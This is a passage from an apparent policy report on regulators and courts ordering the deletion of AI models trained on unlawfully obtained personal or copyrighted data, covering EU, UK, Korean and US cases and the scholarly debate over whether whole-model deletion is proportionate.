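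In X's case, the DPC acted after training had begun. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes this as the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between May and August, and the case ended in September when X made that commitment permanent. The agreement covered the posts but did not require X to destroy any version of Grok already trained on them. The FTC's wording, which covers models developed "in whole or in part" with the data, would have required that. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok.

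The dispute with Meta also prompted the DPC to ask the EDPB for a common European position, because national authorities disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data and what should follow if a company trained it unlawfully. The EDPB answered in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024, which is guidance that national authorities should take "utmost account" of when they decide a case.

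### When a model contains personal data

Whether a model contains personal data matters for deletion because the GDPR lets a regulator order the erasure of personal data. Erasing the model is one way to erase any personal data it contains, but if it contains none, the regulator needs another justification for ordering its deletion.

The EDPB rejected the view that training always makes the data anonymous. It said that models designed to produce information about the people in their training data, such as a voice model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to imitate them, always involve personal data. For all other models, including general-purpose language models, the authority has to examine the particular model.

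A model counts as anonymous only if it passes two tests. The chance that someone with access to the weights could extract personal information from the training data must be insignificant, and so must the chance that someone who only types questions could get it, on purpose or by accident. Both tests apply to "any data subject", so on a strict reading a language model fails if it has memorised details of one man's bankruptcy from a local newspaper's website, even if it reveals nothing about the millions of other people in its training data.

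The chance depends on the means somebody is "reasonably likely" to use. The authority should consider how distinctive the training records are, who can get hold of the model, what other information those people have, and the cost, time and technology needed. The same weights could therefore pass in one setting and fail in another. A hospital that keeps a model on a locked server for five employees faces fewer potential attackers than a company that posts its weights online.

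This also limits what a company can achieve with an output filter. A filter can stop a chatbot from repeating the bankruptcy story, which helps with the second test, but it does nothing against a person who has the weights and runs the model without the filter.

The company has to supply the evidence. The EDPB listed what an authority might ask for: how the developer chose and cleaned its data, whether it used training methods that limit how much the model can retain about any one person, and the results of attacks on the finished model. One such attack is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given record was in the training data. The EDPB warned that resistance to well-known attacks doesn't prove resistance to others. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it can find that the company failed in its duty to prove compliance, even if the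 authority hasn't extracted anyone's data from the model.

### Three scenarios for a model trained unlawfully

The EDPB then considered what happens after a developer trains a model on personal data it processed unlawfully. Suppose firm A copies a million CVs from the web without a legal basis and trains a model on them to rank job applicants.

In the first scenario, A uses the model, which still contains personal data. If the authority orders A to delete the CV data, A must stop processing that data, and the EDPB expects the order in principle to affect later use of the model too. Without an order, the result is less predictable, because the authority has to decide whether training and use are separate activities with separate purposes, and how far the unlawful training affects the lawfulness of the use. If A relies on legitimate interests to run the model, it has to weigh those interests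 against the rights of the people concerned, and the unlawful collection counts against it. Job seekers who never knew that A had their CVs could hardly expect A to use them to judge other people.

In the second scenario, A supplies the model to another firm, B. As section 1 explained, B must appropriately check how A built it. In some cases B will have a document to draw on, because the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law. The EDPB considers this declaration relevant but not conclusive. B's position also depends on what it can do with the data in the model. The risk to the job seekers is lower if A built in restrictions that prevent access to the CVs and that B cannot switch off.

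In the third scenario, A makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it, so the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation. The GDPR does apply to new personal data that users later type in, but the earlier breach does not make that processing unlawful. To rely on this scenario, A must show that the model passes the two tests for anonymity. The EDPB (2025) secretariat said in slides presented a few months later that "the bar is high".

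The third scenario gives a company that broke the law a way to keep its product if a trained model can be anonymised, which depends largely on how well unlearning works. It is less clear whether A could still lose the model. The EDPB said that an authority keeps its powers over the original training even after anonymisation, and referred back to its full list of corrective measures, including erasing the model. It also said that the original breach should not affect the model's later operation. An authority that ordered the erasure of an anonymous model would need to reconcile these statements.

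The opinion treats erasing the whole model as a fallback, after narrower steps such as erasing part of the dataset or retraining. National law may add further restrictions. The EDPB pointed to an Italian rule that bans the use of data processed in breach of data protection law. A regulator could argue that running a model that contains such data amounts to using it, though the Garante issued no order of that kind against OpenAI.

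### Hamburg's argument that language models store no personal data

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority had reached a very different conclusion in a discussion paper. It argued that large language models contain no personal data, so a company that merely stores one is not processing personal data.

Hamburg's argument starts from how a language model handles text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. A surname such as "Kowalczyk" might become three or four tokens, each of which also occurs in many unrelated words. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts which token is likely to come next. Hamburg described the result as a set of statistical relationships between tokens. European courts have treated customer numbers and IP addresses as personal data because each singles out one person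 or device. Hamburg saw nothing in the weights that points to an individual in the same way.

The authority knew that researchers had sometimes recovered training data from language models, but it regarded these attacks as generally too demanding to count as means that someone would reasonably use. It also thought that a correct statement about a person in a model's output does not prove that the model had stored it, since the model predicts text and may be right by chance.

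Hamburg's regulator drew conclusions that would leave little room for model deletion. It said people could exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but could not demand that a company correct or erase the model. Training had to comply with the GDPR, but a violation during training would not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

The EDPB did not name Hamburg in its reasoning, but it answered Hamburg's main argument. It reasoned that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, as long as somebody can extract it. On this view, a model can contain personal data about Kowalczyk even though no single weight refers to him. That depends on whether the right question or attack produces facts about him, and how much effort that takes.

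The disagreement is therefore partly about facts, and the evidence is worse for Hamburg. The EDPB cited research including a 2023 paper by Nasr and colleagues, who spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word, some containing people's contact details. An attack at that price is hard to dismiss as disproportionate effort, and matches of that length are hard to attribute to chance. The finding does not establish that every language model retains personal data. A small model trained on carefully cleaned text might pass the EDPB's tests, and the EDPB's case-by-case approach allows for that, whereas Hamburg's general rule makes no exception for models that fail those tests.

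The UK regulator, the ICO, agreed with the EDPB in December 2024. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *ICO Consultation on Generative AI and Data Protection* lists "AI models do not store personal data" among the misconceptions the ICO wanted to correct. According to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, the ICO also expected developers to build systems that let them identify a specific person's data at every stage, including inside the model. This standard is demanding because nobody has a general method for finding one training example among a deep network's weights. In its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024), the ICO said that a developer who relies on licence terms to control how customers use a model must show that the terms contain effective data protection requirements.

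### The Alipay order

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) ordered the destruction of a model without entering this debate. Alipay, a payments company that worked for Apple, had built the model because Apple wanted to predict whether App Store customers would have enough money to cover their purchases. The model gave each customer a "non-sufficient funds" score.

The data came from Kakao Pay, a Korean mobile wallet. According to the PIPC (2025), Kakao Pay sent Alipay information on its users three times between April and July 2018 so that Alipay could build the model. The 24 types of information included scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, account balances, and how often people had topped up, paid or transferred money in the previous week. From June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data every day, which Alipay used to calculate scores and update the model.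 The transfers covered about 40 million people in total. Many had no connection with Apple's store, because Kakao Pay included Android users in the data. Owners of Apple devices made up less than a fifth of the users who had registered Kakao Pay as a payment method.

The PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) and Apple 2.4 billion won, plus a small additional penalty. It did not fine Alipay, but ordered it to destroy the scoring model "to address the root cause of violations". In its announcement, the PIPC gave no deadline and did not explain how it would check that Alipay had complied.

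The PIPC's reasoning resembles the FTC's. Alipay had to destroy the model because the company had built it with unlawfully transferred data, and the PIPC did not claim that anyone could extract a user's balance from it. Under the EDPB's opinion, the PIPC would have had to ask what the model contained and whether Alipay could fix it. The Korean order was narrower than most of the FTC's because it named one model with one purpose, whereas the FTC usually described a class of models and left the company to work out which ones qualified.

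The Korean case was unusually easy. Kakao Pay's users had not agreed to the transfer of any of the data that built the model, so there was no lawful portion to save. The model did one job for one client, and Alipay lost much less by destroying it than OpenAI would lose by destroying a general-purpose language model. A European regulator that applied the EDPB's factors might have reached the same result, because the violations involved financial data, affected tens of millions of people and lasted for years, and the model was technically simple to delete. The order shows that a regulator outside the United States is willing to use the remedy, but it gives little indication of what the PIPC would do with a model that contains mostly lawful data and a small amount of unlawful data.

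The PIPC's next well-known AI case suggests it does not ask for model deletion automatically. The Chinese company DeepSeek withdrew its chatbot from Korean app stores in February 2025, after investigators found that the chatbot was sending data to servers of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In April the PIPC told DeepSeek to stop unlawful transfers, delete the data it had already sent abroad, publish a privacy policy in Korean and accept follow-up audits. Min's account of the order does not mention deleting a model.

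The Seoul Administrative Court has since examined the facts behind the Alipay order, in a suit Kakao Pay brought against the PIPC over the penalties it had received. The court ruled against Kakao Pay on 11 June 2026. According to *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026), the judges found that users had agreed to let Kakao Pay use their data to identify them and settle bills, but had not specifically consented to a transfer abroad or to the calculation of scores. The ruling strengthens the finding that the data was unlawful, but the court did not review the Alipay order itself or decide whether the PIPC may order a company to destroy a model.

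### Commitments instead of orders in 2026

In 2026, European regulators relied mostly on prevention and persuasion. The Garante continued to impose fines, but they were small. In July it fined the operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000 over poor privacy information, late paperwork and weak protection of minors, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported. Garante Privacy (2026) described a formal warning about deepfakes to people who use services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff to imitate others. The warning does not affect the models behind those services.

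Ireland's approach is the most developed. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes five years of "supervision", a voluntary process separate from the regulator's formal inquiries. Companies bring the commission a product before they start processing personal data, and the commission tries to influence the design. It reported a significant increase in such contacts about AI between 2021 and 2025.

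On 4 December the Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had planned to connect AI agents to people's email and private messages and to train models on what the agents found there, but had committed not to after talks with the regulator. The *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) calls training on private communications a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR, partly because people who write to an agent's owner may not know that the agent exists. Some of the companies also made commitments about sensitive data such as health information. The regulator did not name the companies, but promised further action if necessary.

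Stopping training before it starts avoids the problem of deletion. If a message never reaches the training program, nobody has to clean weights, track down checkpoints or argue about derived models because of it. But this doesn't help with models that companies have already trained.

The agreements reached by the UK regulator, the ICO, were broader but milder. In October 2026 it announced that ten developers had made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) lists clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. Most of these changes are to documentation. For example, Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy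 for people who don't use its products, and that Apple said it would add details to its privacy documents. X and xAI were not included because the ICO was already investigating them.

The ICO acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with UK law, and said it was raising the matter with the government. Two years earlier, it had expected developers to be able to find a person's data inside a model. It now seems to accept that either the technology or the law will have to change. Until one does, the ICO seems unlikely to order a major developer to destroy a model over a practice the whole industry shares.

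The European Commission's "Digital Omnibus" package, proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR to state that developing and operating AI can count as a legitimate interest. This bears directly on the question about OpenAI that the Garante passed to Ireland. The package would also add an exception for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that ends up in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. A developer that discovered such data in its dataset or model would have to remove it. But if removal took disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model, the developer could keep the model as long as it prevented the data from appearing in outputs or otherwise reaching other people, which Bogen and colleagues call suppression.

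## The case for destroying the whole model

In contrast to the proposed European exception, supporters of whole-model deletion think a company that broke the law to build a model should lose it, even if nobody could ever recover the data from it. They make two arguments about what the company gained, one about fines, and one about enforcement.

### Taking away the gain

The first argument is that a wrongdoer should not keep what it gained from the wrong. A model built with unlawfully obtained data is part of that gain, so the company should lose it. Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, in *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (2021), called the idea "simple". They argued that the FTC already had the authority to act on it, because the agency may order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation". They also cited a 1952 Supreme Court decision that allows FTC orders to "close all roads to the prohibited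 goal" instead of forbidding only the exact conduct that broke the law.

The law professor Christina Lee criticizes model deletion overall in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), but one of her examples helps explain the appeal of deletion. An embezzler takes $100,000 from an employer and buys a property, which rises in value to $150,000. The employer may be able to claim the whole property, although it lost only $100,000. It doesn't help the embezzler to prove that they had another $100,000 of their own and could have bought the property honestly, because courts compare what happened with a world in which the embezzler never made the investment.

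Everalbum might similarly have argued that it could have trained an equally good model on public photos. Under the rule applied to the embezzler, this is no defence, because the company chose to use its customers' photos. But the embezzler paid for the entire property with stolen money, so the comparison is weaker when unlawful data is only a small part of what went into a model.

The second argument is that deleting only the data lets the company keep what it gained, because a trained model runs without its training data. In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra In the Matter of Everalbum and Paravision*, Chopra (2021) complained that the FTC had made this mistake in two 2019 settlements, both approved by 3–2 votes. One was over YouTube, and the other let Facebook keep its face recognition technology. Chopra called the Everalbum order "an important course correction".

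The law professor Tiffany Li's argument concerns the people whose data a company took. Li calls the imprint that training data leaves in a model an "algorithmic shadow". Lee explains that Li sees destroying the model as a way to stop that shadow from causing further harm. According to Hutson and Winters's 2022 draft article on model deletion, Li also wants privacy laws to include destruction as a right. But Li calls destruction "radical" and discusses its limitations as both a right and a remedy.

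The argument about shadows depends on what the model still contains, so a company that could really remove the imprint would answer it without destroying the model. But the company might still have gained something from breaking the law, such as a head start over competitors that waited for consent.

### Why not just fine the company?

The third argument is that regulators need a remedy that removes the incentive to break the law, because a company can treat a predictable fine as a cost of doing business, and regulators often can't fine a company for a first violation.

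Chopra's statement supports both premises. He argued that Google and YouTube still profited from their conduct after paying a penalty. Everalbum paid nothing, because the FTC had not turned its past decisions on deceptive data practices into a formal rule. Without a rule, Chopra wrote, the agency could not seek penalties "for even the most egregious offenses when we first discover them". He called the lack of a penalty "unfortunate", so he wanted fines as well as deletion.

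Slaughter and co-authors hoped the Everalbum order would send companies the message that illegally collecting data to train models is "not worth it." In an interview for Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, Slaughter said that remedies should address the incentives that lead companies to break the law.

A simple calculation shows how deletion could change those incentives. Suppose a model will earn a company $50 million, of which $10 million comes from adding photos that the company collected unlawfully. Regulators have a one-in-four chance of discovering this. If the company then has to give up only the extra $10 million, breaking the law has an expected cost of $2.5 million, and the company comes out ahead. If it has to give up the whole model, the expected cost is $12.5 million, and it does not. (This ignores what the model earns before regulators act,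 and the possibility that the company can cheaply train a replacement. Both would weaken the threat.)

In this example, deletion deters the company only because it takes more than the company gained from the wrong. That is hard to reconcile with the first argument, which justifies taking only the gain. A $50 million fine would deter the company just as well, so the third argument depends on regulators being unable or unwilling to impose one. The third argument is therefore stronger in the United States than in Europe, where the GDPR lets regulators fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for a first violation.

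The lawyers Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters argue in *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (2024) that businesses that cause algorithmic harm should lose "significant portions" of their AI work, including datasets and models. In an earlier draft, they conceded "a kernel of truth" in the criticism that deletion is a blunt hammer, but thought it had to be blunt to stop companies from collecting huge amounts of data carelessly. They also expected the threat of deletion to improve record-keeping, since companies with a lot to lose would have good reason to check where their data came from. The draft acknowledges that something as minor as an outdated privacy policy could contaminate a model, and that losing a core model would effectively close some companies.

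The remedy's deterrent effect is less clear. Lee notes that some legal scholars doubt that disgorgement in general is a deterrent. Everalbum's behaviour is some evidence that companies respond to legal risk. It let users in Texas, Illinois, Washington State and the European Union turn face recognition off before it offered everyone else the same choice, and Chopra attributed the extra care in the three states to their biometric privacy laws. But those laws worked without a threat of model deletion, so the example supports strong privacy laws more than this remedy.

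### A clearer rule to enforce

The fourth argument is that an order to destroy the whole model makes it clearer what counts as a breach. If a company must destroy every copy, one surviving copy is a breach, and an inspector who finds it doesn't need a statistical test. If the company may keep the model but must remove the influence of some data, the order also has to set out how much influence may remain and how to measure it, and experts could disagree about both.

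Lee adds that an order aimed at the model avoids two administrative problems. It is hard to put a price on a loss of privacy, and people often can't find out whether a company trained a model on their data. Under such an order, nobody has to calculate what each person lost.

A forgotten checkpoint clearly violates the order, but it may still be hard for the regulator to find. Regulators also need to decide which models an order covers. Hutson and Winters admitted in their draft that this could be difficult, especially when a company has bought a model and then adjusted it. They wrote that the remedy "requires massive trust" in an industry known for misleading claims.

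Hutson and Winters's draft suggests that regulators name the specific models they already know about, that companies be required to keep records of where their data goes, and that independent, government-funded bodies trace the affected models and confirm their deletion. Hutson and Winters also insisted that poor records should not protect a company. The Ring order arguably fails that standard, because it covered only models that Ring could reasonably identify.

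### The fruit of the poisonous tree

Supporters often borrow language from American criminal procedure, where courts exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally. Lee traces this rule to *Weeks v. United States* (1914), in which officers searched a man's house without a warrant and took his letters. The Supreme Court held that the letters should have been returned to him and kept out of his trial. Six years later, it extended the rule to evidence that the police find indirectly through an illegal search. Lawyers now call such evidence the "fruit of the poisonous tree".

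The FTC's remedy developed similarly. The agency first made companies delete the data they had wrongly collected, and later the models derived from it. Both rules are mainly meant to deter misconduct.

But the criminal rule has exceptions. Under the "independent source" exception, prosecutors may use evidence they obtained from a source unrelated to the illegal search. The FTC's orders are consistent with this exception, since Everalbum could have kept a model trained entirely on public images.

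The "inevitable discovery" exception, which allows evidence that the police would have found anyway, is harder to reconcile with model deletion orders. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), for example, a murder suspect led officers to the victim's body after they had unlawfully questioned him, but a search party of about 200 volunteers was already approaching the place. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence. A company could make a similar argument if it could show that it would have built essentially the same model without the unlawful data. The FTC's standard wording, "in whole or in part", does not allow that defence, so model deletion is stricter than the rule its supporters compare it to.

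The embezzler example provides one possible justification, because disgorgement law rejects that kind of defence. There is also a practical one, since a company can most convincingly prove that it didn't need the data by training a comparable model without it. It can then use the new model and delete the old one.

Another difference weakens the analogy more. When a judge excludes a letter, prosecutors can still use the rest of their evidence. A company that has to destroy a model also loses what the lawful data contributed, because it cannot simply cut out the unlawful part.

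Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, propose adapting the criminal rule to models trained on other models' outputs, where it may be impossible to trace a copyrighted novel through several generations of models. If a court found that the first model's training infringed copyright, it would presume that any model "principally derived" from the first was tainted too. The later model's developer could rebut this by proving that the model had an independent, lawful origin, or by rebuilding it or verifiably unlearning the material.

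This proposal would reach models trained only on another model's outputs, which the FTC's wording may not cover. But "principally" is a much higher threshold than "in part". Mukherjee and Chang included these limits partly in response to a warning from the legal scholar Mark Lemley that a strict poisonous-tree rule in intellectual property could penalise valuable products that don't themselves infringe.

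*Wrongful Improvers as a Guiding Principle* (2022) draws on property law instead. It compares a company that builds algorithms from misappropriated data to someone who takes another person's property and improves it. Traditionally, a person who knowingly takes a neighbour's timber and makes barrels from it can lose the barrels, while courts are more lenient if the person honestly believed the timber was theirs. Under this approach, the company's state of mind would matter, whereas the FTC's definitions of affected work product do not mention it.

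### Requests from states and private litigants

Wilf-Townsend observed that other public enforcers and private litigants have begun to ask for model deletion. In 2022, Texas sued Meta for running face recognition without users' consent on photos they had uploaded to Facebook. It asked the court to order Meta to destroy any neural network or algorithm "trained or improved" with face data the company had unlawfully captured in Texas. According to Lee, a 2015 class action over the same conduct did not ask for this.

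Meta settled with Texas for $1.4 billion in 2024 and did not have to delete a model. The case fits the argument about fines, since a state that can get that much money has less need to order the technology destroyed.

A Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. She asked for its models to be deleted, arguing that the company had trained them on her son's intimate personal data and that the chatbot was dangerous to use. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms.

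Lee bases a different remedy on each of these two grounds. Deleting a model because of how a company obtained its data resembles disgorgement, while deleting it because it is dangerous resembles a product recall. Car makers, for example, had to recall vehicles with Takata airbags before investigators knew why the airbags were rupturing. The argument from unlawful gain doesn't support deleting a dangerous model that a company trained lawfully. Anyone seeking its deletion has to show that it is too harmful to stay in use and that a smaller fix would not be enough.

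Copyright owners have a more established legal basis for their requests. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that American copyright law lets courts order the destruction of infringing material. This power covers infringing copies and articles that can be used to reproduce them. To use it against a model, a copyright owner would probably have to argue that the model contains copies of the work or is a means of producing them, neither of which the FTC's wording requires.

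The New York Times asked for the destruction of both training sets and models when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. The case was still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

The main result so far has been the destruction of data. In a class action by authors against Anthropic, a judge ruled in 2025 that training models on books was fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, along with copies made from them, but it did not have to destroy any models. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to the Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026).

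Because the judge had found the training itself lawful, the authors had little basis for demanding that the models be destroyed. A developer whose training was found unlawful would be more exposed to that demand. In September 2026, according to the same article, an appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defence for training a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. The appeal was about whether the copying was lawful, so the court did not decide what ROSS would have to destroy.

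## The case that whole-model deletion is often the wrong remedy

Wilf-Townsend proposes a test that a judge could use to decide what ROSS or a similar company must destroy. It starts from the view that the FTC has probably used the remedy sensibly so far, because the models in cases such as Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum were specialised tools that seem to have got much of their value from the data at issue. But the phrase "in whole or in part" sets no minimum for how much the data must have contributed to a model, which Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule.

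### When the model is worth far more than the data added

OpenAI reportedly trained its 2023 model GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.2 million tokens, which Wilf-Townsend calculates is 0.000009% of the total. If OpenAI had broken the law by using them, or by using a single 500-word blog post, the FTC's wording would cover all of GPT-4, although most of the model's value lies in tasks like writing code and translating.

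Ordinary disgorgement is limited to the gain from the wrong, and the claimant usually has to offer evidence for a reasonable estimate of that gain. The following example, with invented figures, shows how far deletion can depart from that.

Suppose a company trained a customer-service model on 10 million conversations and had obtained 100,000 of them, or 1%, unlawfully. The model will earn $40 million over the rest of its life. A lawful replacement would cost $6 million to train, and the company would lose another $4 million in profit while waiting for it.

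| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | The unlawful 1% is like the rest | The unlawful 1% is the only Spanish data |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the existing model | 40 | 40 |
| Profit from a model without the unlawful data | 39.8 | 25 |
| Value the unlawful data added | 0.2 | 15 |
| Cost of retraining and waiting | 10 | 10 |
| Total loss if the company must delete and retrain | 10.2 | 25 |

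The share of the training data that was unlawful is a poor guide to how much of the model's value came from it. If the unlawful 1% of conversations were about as useful as the rest, deletion costs the company 51 times what it gained from them. If it can't afford to retrain, it loses the full $40 million, or 200 times the gain. But if that 1% let the company sell to Spanish-speaking customers, deletion costs less than twice the gain.

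Supporters of deletion can reply that a penalty should exceed the gain because regulators miss many violations. Wilf-Townsend accepts this, but not that it justifies a penalty of any size. If regulators catch one violation in four, a penalty of four times the gain, or $800,000 for the ordinary conversations, is enough to deter. The $10.2 million loss from deletion would be the right size only if regulators caught about one violation in 51. That rate isn't absurd, since companies rarely disclose their training data, but the FTC's wording doesn't require anyone to argue that detection is so rare. For the Spanish data, the right penalty at a one-in-four detection rate would be $60 million, so deletion would be too weak.

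A rule that ignores proportion also gives people with small claims a lot of bargaining power. Anyone whose blog post was in a training set could threaten a developer's main product and demand a settlement based on the model's value instead of the harm they suffered. Defenders of deletion can point out that a public agency chooses its cases, and that the FTC did not demand deletion of Amazon's existing Alexa models. But private litigants don't have a public agency's reasons for restraint, and some already ask for deletion.

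### What a court would weigh

Wilf-Townsend would have a judge begin with rough estimates of the model's value and of how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is probably appropriate. A judge doesn't need precise figures to see that John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* contributes little to GPT-4, or that Cambridge Analytica's work depended on Facebook profiles. The estimate is harder when a company has fine-tuned a general model on a small, specialised and unlawful dataset.

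Margot Kaminski, who reviewed Wilf-Townsend's and Lee's articles for Jotwell, objects that this step could undo one of deletion's main benefits, which is that nobody has to put a price on anything. Different methods of valuing data give different results. In the table, the ordinary conversations are worth $200,000, the amount the company would lose by leaving them out. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what a dataset adds over every order in which the company could have added its data. With two datasets there are two orders. If the company could have trained a poor model worth $1 million on the 100,000 conversations alone, they add $1 million when they come first and $0.2 million when they come last, so their Shapley value is (1 + 0.2)/2 = $0.6 million. That is three times the other estimate but a small fraction of $10.2 million. A rough figure would be enough to decide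 this case, but not one where the data supplied around half the value.

Even if the unlawful data added little to the model, a judge could order deletion because the company knew it was breaking the law. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Amazon. According to the FTC, Amazon repeatedly discovered over several years that it was keeping location data customers had asked it to delete, and each time failed to fix the problem. By contrast, if a developer bought a dataset from a supplier who misdescribed its contents, evidence that the developer took care and acted in good faith would count against deletion.

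The judge would then compare the hardship on each side, as courts do when a building stands partly on a neighbour's land. Courts have usually let the building stand and made its owner pay if the intrusion was small, removal would be expensive and the builder didn't know about the intrusion. Deleting a model is similarly hard to justify if the unlawful data was a small and not very valuable part of the training data, the developer had no reason to doubt its legality, retraining would be extremely expensive, and the model will do the plaintiff little further harm. But if the model reveals the plaintiff's private information and nobody can prevent that, the balance may favour deletion even if the developer is innocent.

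Courts give somewhat less weight to the defendant's interests because it has broken the law. They also consider the public, since scientists or doctors may depend on the model, or it may be doing a small amount of harm to each of thousands of people besides the plaintiff. Wilf-Townsend suggests class actions when the harm is spread this way, because one blogger's interest will always look small beside a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

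Agencies need to take more care than private plaintiffs to avoid destroying a useful model, even when most of its value came from unlawful data. A private plaintiff who wins a deletion order can sell the company the right to keep the model, so a valuable model will probably survive. An agency can't easily make that bargain, because it would be taking money to let a company go on benefiting from a violation, and it doesn't know how much the victims mind.

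### Customers and developers who did nothing wrong

Lee's main objection is that deletion often penalises the wrong people. Lee discussed the article making this argument on a podcast in August 2026, when it was still forthcoming (Frazier and Lee 2026, *Algorithmic Disgorgement with Christina Lee*), but Kaminski sets out the argument in a Jotwell review.

Lee distinguishes data-based disgorgement, which responds to how somebody obtained the training data, from use-based disgorgement, which resembles a product recall. To get a recall, a regulator has to show a pattern of dangerous defects in normal or foreseeable use, but not that the maker did anything wrong. Recalls range from a warning label or a minor repair to a halt in production and refunds. The EU's AI Act already lets authorities order the recall or withdrawal of an AI system.

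A deletion order may have little effect on the wrongdoer if it is based on data when the wrong was in how the technology was used. The FTC objected to how Rite Aid used face recognition, but it defined what had to be deleted by the data involved. Rite Aid ran pharmacies and didn't sell models, so if anyone lost a valuable model, it was probably a vendor.

The same thing can happen when a company buys its data. Suppose a broker obtains medical records unlawfully and assures a developer that the patients consented. The developer trains a model, and 300 clinics use software that runs on it. If a regulator makes the developer delete the model, the developer loses its investment and the clinics lose their software, but the broker keeps its fee. The damage spreads further with a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies build on. One order could shut down a tutoring app,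 a legal search tool and a translation service whose makers have never heard of the broker.

Users who have already downloaded a model's weights, such as a clinic, could keep using it after a deletion order. Wilf-Townsend notes that an order against Meta over its Llama model would not reach the millions of copies that other people hold, because court orders normally bind only the parties to a case. In an article for the legal website Lawfare, Jeremy Straub also doubted that the FTC could make an uninvolved third party destroy its technology or could reach algorithms outside the United States.

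Defenders of deletion reasonably reply that if harm to customers were enough to prevent it, a company could protect itself by signing up as many customers as possible, and the biggest developers would be the best protected. A regulator could instead give customers time to switch, and customers could seek compensation from the developer. This would work well for a tool that summarises emails, but less well for hospital software that took a year to test. Lee accepts that an egregious offence or a very large potential harm might justify deletion.

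### Whether the FTC has the authority

No company has fought a deletion order, so the FTC's power to impose one is untested. A company's decision to settle and delete its model rather than fight the agency doesn't show that a court would have ordered the deletion. According to Straub's Lawfare article, even supporters of the remedy think a challenge might succeed.

Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for a permanent injunction. In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this power covers orders about future conduct but not orders to hand over past gains. Wilf-Townsend thinks the ruling therefore doesn't bar model deletion, since no money changes hands and the order prevents future use of the model. On this view, it helps the FTC that "algorithmic disgorgement" is not really disgorgement.

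But this defence makes it harder to justify deleting a whole model in every case. If deletion is lawful because it prevents future harm, the FTC should be able to say what harm the model would do. A central argument for deletion, that the company gained from breaking the law, is about past conduct rather than future harm. A court considering an injunction would also weigh the interests of both sides and the public, so it would probably consider whether deletion is proportionate, even though the FTC's wording does not mention proportionality.

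Defenders can cite Slaughter's argument that the FTC may order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation". They can also point out that *AMG* concerned what the agency can get from a court under Section 13(b), not orders it issues itself, such as those against Everalbum and Avast. Critics could reply that deleting a huge model over one photo is not reasonably tailored.

Kaminski suggests in Jotwell that FTC commissioners may have been trying to replace powers the agency was losing. The dates only partly support this, because the FTC had ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete its algorithms and announced the Everalbum settlement before the Court ruled in April 2021. The ruling may help explain why the agency later used the remedy more often, but not why it started using it.

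In 2022 the FTC considered writing a similar remedy into a regulation, which might have given the remedy a firmer legal basis. Commissioner Mark Meador, speaking for himself at a privacy conference in Washington on 30 March 2026, said the agency's current leaders don't want to set rules for companies in advance (Duball, 2026, *FTC Commissioner Meador stresses agency preference for 'case-by-case' enforcement*).

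At the same event, Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, took this as a sign that the agency might drop them. But Meador also said that "all options are definitely on the table" and that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". Together, these remarks leave model deletion available if it solves the problem, a condition that Wilf-Townsend and Lee would probably accept. The FTC's settlements are better evidence that it has become reluctant to order deletion. Neither the one with OkCupid, announced the same day, nor a $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney required the company to delete any data.

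### What a company keeps after deletion

Another complaint about deletion is that it takes too little. After an order to delete Everalbum's models, its engineers still know what they learned from building those models and the early versions they discarded. The company also keeps its training code, lawful data, customers and reputation.

Soon after the Everalbum settlement, lawyers Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) asked in *FTC Breaks New Ground on Retention of Intellectual Property and Data* whether deletion destroyed the company's intellectual property or only one implementation of it, and whether Everalbum could rebuild its models with properly obtained data. Since the order allowed training on photos used with consent, Everalbum could start again with a much better idea of what would work.

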